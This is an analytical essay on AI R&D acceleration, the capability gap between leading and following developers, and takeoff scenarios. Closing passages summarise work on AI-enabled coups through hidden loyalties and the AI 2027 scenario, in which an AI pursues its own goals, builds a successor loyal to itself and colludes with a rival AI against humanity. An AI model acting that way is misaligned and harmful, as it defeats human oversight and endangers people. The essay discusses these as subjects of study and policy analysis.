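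The estimate of 1.9 is sensitive to METR's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also really be speeding up more than its competitors, as one would expect if its private models were giving it an advantage. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

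The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Infobae notes that Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not launched. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could still claim that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. Outsiders who measure lags from public models would therefore notice an acceleration late.

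An acceleration of this kind need not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would do so only if each extra point on the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive, which is roughly how much more efficient training must become to gain the next point. They estimate the gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They call the calculation rough and think the figure has been rising. The estimate predates METR's assessment, but both can be right, since AI could double the pace of progress once without making each later improvement come faster than the last.

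Better tests may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research skills of public models are also getting harder to measure.

### How the remaining human work limits the speed-up

Making part of a job faster leaves the rest of the job taking as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

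$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a research project takes ten weeks and AI can do six weeks of the work ten times as fast, those six weeks shrink to 0.6. The project then takes 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other four weeks would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5.

Anthropic has run into this limit. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and checking that code has become the slow step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The law might also explain why their answers are so much higher than METR's estimate. A twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the company's research, and none on the rest, would double the overall pace.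 But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Code output is easier to count, but what it implies is also disputed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree.

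Readers of Kwa's note considered a case in which every unit of progress needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only have doubled their code output. An eightfold rise would mean that coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time, which is hard to believe. More likely, much of the extra code tests ideas that people would not have bothered with before, and few of those ideas turn out to be good.

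The limit also affects how much a leader gains from having the best model. Suppose the leader's model does its share of research ten times as fast as a person, and the follower's older model does the same share five times as fast:

| Share of research AI can do | Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Leader's pace relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
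| 95% | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 2 |

When people do 40% of the work, a model twice as fast as the follower's makes the leader only 13% faster overall. The leader is 65% faster when people do 5% of the work, and twice as fast when they do none. The example favors the follower, because its older model would probably do a smaller share of the research and the follower would have fewer chips for experiments. METR's estimate of a doubling is close to the top row, where starting from last season's model slows a follower only a little.

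The share could rise quickly. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly reach near-full automation by the end of that year. METR saw no clear sign that algorithms, compute or data would be a bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

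A trend can also slow once the easy tasks have been automated. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stall when the parts it cannot improve hold back the rest. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. If the remaining work takes long experiments to judge, the last 5% could take much longer to automate than Todd's extrapolation implies, and the follower would still have a chance to stay close until then.

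## When does a lag of months become a large gap in capability?

A lag becomes a large gap when the leader's capability doubles several times within it. With a six-month lag, the leader is 2.8 times as capable as the follower if its capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. But followers might also catch up faster when progress speeds up, and then the gap would widen much less.

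The doubling times, catch-up rates and delays in these calculations are illustrative values, not forecasts, chosen to show how the quantities depend on each other.

### A follower with a fixed lag

Let F be the leader's capability and A the follower's, both measured in something that can double, such as effective compute. If the leader's capability doubles every T months, then after t months it is

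$$F(t) = F_0\,2^{t/T}$$

A follower that always stays L months behind has what the leader had L months ago, so A(t) = F(t − L). Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{F(t)}{A(t)} = \frac{2^{t/T}}{2^{(t-L)/T}} = 2^{L/T}$$

The ratio depends only on how many doublings fit into the lag:

| Lag | Leader doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
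| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year, somewhat slower than the thirteenfold implied by 80,000 Hours' figures for China's lag.

The size of the ratio also depends on what the measure counts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The ECI is a similar scale, because each added point multiplies the odds that a model will solve a given task. At 1.1 points a month, a six-month lag is a gap of 6.6 points, and at four times that pace it is about 26 points. The same change can raise the ratio from 2.8 to 64, since 2.8 to the fourth power is about 64. Neither the gap in points nor the ratio measures how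 much more useful the leader's model would be.

### A follower that closes part of the gap

A fixed lag assumes that the follower speeds up exactly as much as the leader. Economists have an older model that doesn't. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. They began with a fixed lag but found it unsatisfactory, partly because people should adopt techniques faster when they have more to gain from them. They then assumed that the speed of catching up is proportional to the gap:

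$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \varphi\,(F - A)$$

For AI developers, φ would combine everything that helps a follower learn from the leader, including distillation, published methods and hired researchers, with how fast the follower can train on what it learns.

Suppose F grows at a continuous rate g, which is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, or 0.173 a month for a four-month doubling. The ratio between the two developers stays constant when the follower also grows at rate g, so that dA/dt = gA. Substituting this into the equation gives gA = φ(F − A), and dividing both sides by φA gives

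$$\frac{F}{A} = 1 + \frac{g}{\varphi}$$

If the ratio is higher than this, the follower grows faster than the leader and the ratio falls. If it is lower, the follower grows more slowly and the ratio rises. The lag is the time the leader took to grow by that ratio, so e^{gL} = 1 + g/φ and

$$L = \frac{\ln(1 + g/\varphi)}{g}$$

A six-month lag with a four-month doubling time corresponds to a φ of about 0.095 a month, which means the follower would close about 9% of the gap in a month if the leader stopped improving.

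If the leader speeds up fourfold and doubles every month while φ stays the same, the ratio rises from 2.8 to 8.3 and the lag falls from six months to about three. The ratio is already 4.4 after one month and 7 after three. Anyone tracking only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up, even though the leader's advantage had tripled.

If φ also rises fourfold, the ratio stays at 2.8 and the lag falls to six weeks. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether followers get faster at copying as leaders get faster at research.

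The lag would probably shrink at least somewhat as leaders speed up, because AI also speeds up the work of reproducing known results. If leaders speed up by shortening their training runs, and the method leaks, followers' runs get shorter too. But a follower cannot copy a model faster than it can train its own. If training kept taking the roughly three months that Epoch AI estimated, the lag could not fall below that, and a leader that doubled its capability every month would stay at least 8 times as capable as the follower.

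Existing data cannot yet show whether φ is rising or falling. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the whole frontier doubled its pace and φ did not change, the lag would fall from 6 months to 4.4 and the ratio would rise from 2.8 to 4.7. That 1.6-month drop would be hard to detect because it is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag.

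### Adding a release delay

A follower that learns from public models is chasing an older version of the leader. If the leader releases each model D months after it starts using it, the follower's equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \varphi\,\big(F(t-D) - A\big)$$

The public model's capability is F(t − D), which is smaller than F by a factor of e^{gD}. The follower settles at the same distance behind the public model as before, so its distance behind the leader's best model is

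$$\frac{F}{A} = e^{gD}\left(1 + \frac{g}{\varphi}\right), \qquad L = D + \frac{\ln(1+g/\varphi)}{g}$$

A delay of three months is slightly less than the 105 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the general sale of a similar model. These illustrative cases show how the delay interacts with the speed of progress:

| Leader's doubling time | φ per month | Release delay | Lag behind the leader's best model | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
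|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.095 | none | 6 months | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 0.095 | 3 months | 9 months | 4.8 |
| 1 month | 0.095 | none | 3.1 months | 8.3 |
| 1 month | 0.095 | 3 months | 6.1 months | 67 |
| 1 month | 0.38 | none | 1.5 months | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 0.38 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 23 |

Three months of delay multiplies the ratio by 1.7 when progress is slow and by 8 when it is fast. With fast progress, even a follower that could copy every public model instantly would be behind by a factor of 8. The first and fourth rows have almost the same lag, but the leader's advantage is more than twenty times as large in the fourth. In that case, outsiders would see a public model only 8.3 times as capable as the follower's.

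The multiplier would stay at 1.7 if the leader cut its delay in proportion, from three months to about three weeks. Competition between leaders encourages shorter delays, since a three-month-old model would be far behind a rival's new one. Safety testing makes delays harder to shorten if it takes a fixed amount of time. The formula probably understates the effect of withholding because it treats g as fixed, whereas a leader that uses a private model for research might raise g.

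### Adding the follower's own research

Followers also make progress without copying. If a follower's own research would make it grow at rate h, its equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \varphi\,(F-A) + hA$$

Setting dA/dt equal to gA again gives

$$\frac{F}{A} = 1 + \frac{g-h}{\varphi}$$

for h below g. If h is at least as high as g, the follower draws level and has nothing left to copy.

Research and copying can each explain the same observed lag, but they lead to different forecasts. Suppose half the follower's growth comes from its own research. A six-month lag at a four-month doubling time then requires a φ of only about 0.047. If the leader's growth and the follower's own research both speed up fourfold, the ratio rises to 8.3, as before. If the follower's research doesn't speed up at all, perhaps because it lacks the chips to run AI researchers, the ratio rises to 13.8.

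With no copying, φ is zero and the ratio grows at rate g − h for as long as the leader's research is faster. If h is half of g, the ratio doubles every eight months at the slow pace and every two months at the fast one. Any copying, however slow, eventually stops the ratio from growing, so long as the leader's growth rate stays constant. Stopping distillation alone would not bring φ to zero, because followers would still read papers and hire people. China would be an estimated 13 months behind without distillation, rather than 6.5. At a four-month doubling time, that would raise the American lead from a ratio of about 3.1 to about 9.5.

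### When research speeds itself up

So far the leader has grown at a constant rate, but in a software intelligence explosion that rate rises. The Forethought report by Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, uses a toy model to show when this happens. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

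Eth and Davidson describe the balance with one number, r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. The research needed for each new doubling grows by a factor of 2^{1/r}, while the AI workforce grows by a factor of 2. Each doubling therefore takes

$$2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, and with r = 3, each takes only 63% as long.

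When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, which means that the curve has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. If s is the number of months left before the asymptote, the leader's capability is proportional to s^{−r/(r−1)}. A follower with a fixed lag is where the leader was when it had s + L months left, so

$$\frac{F}{A} = \left(1 + \frac{L}{s}\right)^{r/(r-1)}$$

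With r = 2 the exponent is 2. For a lag of six months, the formula gives:

| Months before the asymptote | Leader's doubling time at that moment | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 months | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2.1 months | 4 |
| 3 | 1 month | 9 |
| 1 | 11 days | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1 day | 3,721 |

The ratio grows without limit even though the lag stays constant. This is still true if the follower closes a fixed share of the gap, because g rises without limit and φ does not.

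Real software will reach a ceiling before the asymptote, and the maximum gap depends on how high that ceiling is. If software can improve at most tenfold from its level 12 months before the asymptote, the ratio between leader and follower peaks at 6.7 when the leader reaches the ceiling, and the follower catches up six months later. The peak is 36 if software can improve a hundredfold, and about 2,600 if it can improve ten-thousandfold.

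A wide gap can open even if progress slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r = 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. A follower that automated its research six months after the leader would be about 14 times behind at that point and about 4 times behind four months later.

### Why growth may not reach an asymptote

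Ord argues that models like this one make an asymptote look too easy to reach. They treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish a successor before the successor can do research. He calls the time from one system to its successor the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink quickly toward zero.

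The capability gap depends on how many generations the follower is behind. If each generation takes three months and is eight times as capable as the last, a six-month lag is two generations, so the leader's AI is 64 times as capable as the follower's.

Ord gives an example of growth that keeps speeding up without an asymptote, at 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. The leader would be about 6 times ahead of a follower with a fixed six-month lag after six months, and about 220 times ahead after twelve. In practice, a gap that large may matter as much as one that grows toward infinity.

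He considers it plausible that growth would go through phases. It would start at the pace human researchers set, speed up as AI takes over the work, settle at a fast but steady rate when the generation time stops shrinking, and finally level off. For a follower with a fixed lag, the ratio would start small, grow, stay high for a while, and then shrink. He also expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

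The last phase closes the gap only if both developers have the same ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of neural networks, silicon chips, the available training data and the system that started the process. Two developers with the same kind of chips and networks might still differ in their data or their starting system. The follower could then level off below the leader.

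Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the loop. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a threefold gain to shorten its training runs and the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Repeating this would keep cutting the time between generations. Ord agrees that this time could fall a good deal but expects each kind of improvement to need some minimum time. Past data cannot settle this disagreement, because developers have used long training runs partly by choice and partly because of technical limits. Developers that expected their models to become obsolete within weeks would train them faster.

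### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known estimates of r come from comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson collected these, mostly from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
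| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4, very rough |

They thought the image recognition estimate was the most relevant to frontier AI. They raised it to roughly 1 to 4 to account for improvements it leaves out, such as better post-training and new abilities. But researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year, so some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments. To account for a fixed stock of chips, they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2. This range includes the threshold of 1, so the estimates don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

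Later work has not narrowed the range much. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put most of the probability above 1, but their ranges again included values below it. They also warned that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect, and argued for experiments instead of more analysis of the same kind of data.

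The most recent restatement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. It relies on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. After six months at that pace, a follower six months behind would be missing progress that would take five years at today's pace.

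That timing depends heavily on r. If software initially doubles every six months, the formula for doubling times implies a tenfold speed-up after about 1.4 years with r = 1.9 and after 3.9 years with r = 1.2. A faster start would shorten both times.

Chan and colleagues also review possible obstacles. One is that experiments might need more computing power as models grow. If the need grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers do not know whether the need grows that fast, because small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones well. Long training runs could also limit progress, though developers can keep improving an existing model through post-training. Data could run short too, though this is less of a concern in AI research than in fields such as biology, where experiments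 are slow and noisy.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tasks that AI cannot do would hold progress back. It models research in several sectors, each of which helps the others, and lets higher economic output pay for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. This held even when some tasks stayed hard to automate, as long as automation advanced fast enough. But the six-year figure comes from trends in AI progress, so it is subject to the same doubts about measurement as the estimates of r.

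Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham are similarly cautious about their own model, which produced the earlier estimate of a 15% threshold. In a July 2026 note from METR, they call its calibration very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

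### What could be measured

The catch-up rate φ has the largest effect on these results, and outsiders could estimate it from figures they already publish. Rearranging the formula for the lag gives

$$\varphi = \frac{g}{e^{gL}-1}$$

An analyst who knows the frontier's growth rate and the follower's lag can calculate φ each quarter and see whether it rises with g. This requires a measure of capability that can double, and it counts the follower's own research as copying. ByteDance reportedly does not distill, so it could be used to make a rough estimate of h, although it can still learn from published research.

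Companies would have to supply the other numbers. Calculating the release delay requires the date when staff first used each model, which outsiders know for very few models. Estimating r properly requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this. Ord suggests that companies should also have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and RL. He adds that even good data on the returns to research over a limited period cannot show whether growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on what happens later.

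The ceiling on AI capability limits how large a gap an intelligence explosion can open, but nobody can measure it in advance. Eth and Davidson give two indirect reasons to think it is well above human level. Humans are probably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. The first AI systems that can automate AI research will also probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that better software could reach the same capability with much less.

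## Would a lead of months leave one dominant actor or several?

At the lags measured so far, a rapid takeoff would more likely leave several powerful developers than one. A single winner becomes plausible if automated research speeds up progress so much that the leader nearly completes the takeoff before its rivals are well into it. The leader would still have to turn better software into control over factories, armies or governments before anyone could stop it. A country with most of the world's chips is better placed to do that than a company with several close competitors.

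### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares the lag between the leading project and the next one with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days and the next project is months behind, the leader finishes before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, a project a few months behind goes through the same stages at almost the same time. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a page from an online reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's threshold for a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to dominate the world completely.

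Most of the dispute is about takeoffs of intermediate speed. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarizes Bostrom's categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Lags of months to a few years were normal in earlier races for strategic technologies. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. A lag of that size decides the outcome only if the takeoff is fast or at the short end of moderate.

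Bostrom expected progress to accelerate rapidly after the "crossover", which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes as the point where the AI itself contributes most of what drives its further improvement. Anthropic's figure of 26% of research led by Claude, under human supervision, suggests that the leaders had not reached it by August 2026. Chan and colleagues calculated that the pace of progress might rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A follower six months behind would be about two-thirds of the way through that period when the leader finished it, so Bostrom's comparison gives no clear winner.

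### Do improvements stay inside one project?

The comparison also leaves out what a follower learns from the leader during the takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought one AI system could improve itself until it far outstripped everything else, because AI systems would have difficulty trading what they had learned. Systems with different designs would store knowledge in incompatible forms. Even if two copies of one program saw the same apple, each might form a concept of it that the other could not read. He noted that programmers could buy databases of chess games, but nobody bought another program's learned understanding of chess.

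Hanson (2008), in *Test Near, Apply Far*, argued that people should explain unfamiliar events with ideas that have worked on familiar ones. Technologies usually start in many incompatible versions and then converge on a standard. Groups that share improvements tend to beat loners who start from scratch, and he expected AI to need so much accumulated content that no loner could produce it. In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list message, Hanson had argued that an isolated AI would need an enormous advantage in internal sharing to win alone, because most innovation comes from sharing between people even though people share ideas far more easily inside their own heads.

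Distillation has settled part of this argument in Hanson's favor. DeepSeek passed much of R1's skill in contest mathematics to Alibaba's Qwen models by training them on text R1 had generated, without translating one network's concepts into another's. Developers have also converged on similar networks, as Hanson expected. But he called it "pure fantasy" to reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and pretraining on web text looks much like that. He was closer to right when he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what people had already worked out, much of which is on the web.

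Yudkowsky's conclusion could still turn out right because a leader can deliberately keep its improvements to itself, a reason he did not give. Anthropic may be doing this with Models 2, 3 and 4. Outsiders can distill a model's skill from its text only if they can get that text, and the text reveals little about the method that produced the skill.

### Gradual takeoff and hoarded ideas

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the heir to Hanson's side of the debate. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth on record.

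Christiano argues that developers try to make every system as useful as they can. Before anyone builds an overwhelmingly capable AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one, and it will already have changed the economy. People who expect a sudden jump often point to humans, who built a civilization with brains only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas developers select for usefulness all along. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the post in 2021, they began with his remark that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence exists, not after.

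If Christiano is right, the leader will face rivals with nearly equal AI and governments that have had years of warning. Progress so far fits his account better, since frontier scores have climbed steadily and several companies have stayed close together. That progress does not test his predictions for when AI does most of the research.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted a gradual takeoff but argued that a single project might still dominate. He gave at least a 30% chance that one would gain the ability to do so. He reasoned from military history that a great power with weapons 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a lead of 0.3 to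 3 years should be worth as much as 30 years was then.

By the same conversion, the lags of four to seven months measured in 2026 would equal about 3 to 6 years of industrial-era progress at a tenfold speed-up, which is far too little, and 33 to 58 years at a hundredfold speed-up, which would be enough. In Kokotajlo's own example, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years. His conversion gives 5 to 50 years, though he may have assumed that history would have sped up further by then.

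In his model, the leader would build its advantage by hoarding ideas. Every project can use all public ideas plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas can use the most ideas, even though it discovers far fewer than the rest of the world combined. He expected leading AI companies to "go quiet" and live on money from investors or governments for about five years. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one company.

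Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 90 ideas that a follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a month, mostly from public sources. The follower needs nine months to reach the leader's present stock. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 100 ideas a month and needs less than one month. To keep a nine-month lead, the leader would have to hoard ten times as many ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that when one project produces only a small part of all progress, its lead in time shrinks automatically as progress speeds up.

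The correction may go too far. If history runs ten times as fast, then by Kokotajlo's own reasoning the lead needed for domination also shrinks tenfold, and the two effects cancel. One reader suggested that the number of ideas matters, not the time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If so, faster progress alone neither helps nor hurts the leader, and the outcome depends on how much of the important research happens inside one organization. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of that research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also agreed with a reader that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader.

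He also worried too little about money. In 2019 he could point to DeepMind, which lost its parent company large sums every year. Frontier training now costs so much that leaders rely on sales to pay for it, and in 2026 they put most of their best models on the market.

### How better software becomes power

Software improvements can produce only limited progress on a fixed stock of chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A follower six months behind would be missing a year and a half of progress at the three-year rate and five years at the ten-year rate.

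When both sides approach the same limit on software progress, the leader still has its advantage in chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China does. China also imports and rents computing power, but it still couldn't run nearly as many copies of an equally good model. A lead in chips could therefore outlast a lead in software by years, because distillation doesn't help a country manufacture chips.

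Physical industry also grows more slowly than software can improve. Suppose robots build factories and more robots, and industrial output doubles every year, which would be extraordinarily fast. A six-month lead would then amount to a factor of 1.4 in industrial output, compared with a factor of 64 in software that doubles every month. Rivals could build weapons nearly as fast as the leader, so better designs would give the leader a large military advantage only if each of its weapons were as effective as many of theirs.

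Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, the leader would also need a way to find and disable hidden missiles and submarines, and nobody has shown that AI could supply one in time.

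The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not dominate the Soviet Union, which shows how hard it is to turn a lead into domination. JoshuaFox, a member of the reading group, thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities at once. Another member, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have provoked it to take the rest of Europe. A third, Larks, added that a government is unlikely to accept a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of world control, whereas an AI that cared only about the expected payoff might.

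Companies start from a much smaller base. The group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano, who took part, pointed out that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A developer that spends $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold rise to reach the same level, $10 trillion. That is easier to imagine but still far more than a lead of months provides at present rates of progress.

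A leader might also win without attacking anyone, by outgrowing its rivals. Under exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep their shares of world output. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also from Forethought, considers what happens if AI makes growth faster than exponential, so that larger economies grow faster. For example, if two economies start at 60 and 40 and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size, the smaller will have grown only two and a half times when the larger has grown tenfold. The larger will then have 86% of their combined output, and it will have 98% when it has grown a hundredfold.

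RAND calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage. It arises when better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another and widen the gap. The calculation assumes that nothing passes between the two economies. If the smaller one can copy the larger one's technology, or withhold minerals or machines that the larger one needs, the gap grows more slowly or stops growing. Distillation is a form of copying, so restricting it matters more if growth works this way.

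A small group can also take over a country that is already powerful. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and police, who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. It describes three ways this might happen. Officials or executives might deploy AI systems loyal only to them, a developer might build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army then adopt, or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. In the third case, the lead that matters is the leading company's lead over its own government, and a few months of secret capability might be enough for a takeover.

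### How rivals and governments could respond

Everyone with something to lose would have months or years to react. Yudkowsky thought runaway improvement lasting two years would still fit his argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

If a company leads, the most likely reaction comes from its own government. Christiano told the reading group that a firm with a dominant economic position was much more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's without serious consequences. Governments have already used milder forms of this power, such as the American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government can also merge other projects into one, which would turn a narrow lead between companies into a wider one between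 countries.

Rival states could shorten the leader's advantage by stealing its work, or stop the leader altogether through sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges American frontier research to be vulnerable to both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence would disable the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Since each state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

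Deterrence works only if states can see the attempt. A missile silo shows up on satellite images, but a software intelligence explosion could happen inside existing data centers without visible changes, using models unknown to outsiders. States might strike too late, or strike a project that was no threat. The threat of a strike is more credible against new data centers and chip factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Deterrence is therefore weakest against a software intelligence explosion, where a lead of months matters most.

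A coalition of followers could also pool its research. Kokotajlo doubted that it would, because he thought AI progress depended on a few gifted people talking face to face, and those exchanges are harder to share than goods are to trade. But Chinese developers already come close to pooling by publishing open-weight models that their competitors build on.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows these mechanisms month by month. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and the main follower is a Chinese project, DeepCent. OpenBrain doesn't release its strongest models and uses them for its own research. In early 2027 China steals the weights of one of them, Agent-2, and concentrates its researchers and chips in a single project. By the autumn, OpenBrain's Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week,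 and researchers find signs that it is pursuing its own goals.

A committee of company and government officials then must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, they continue because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the American government transfers computing power from the trailing companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to an older model, and uses its lead of about three months to build a safer one. The small group that oversees the safer AI ends up with enormous power.

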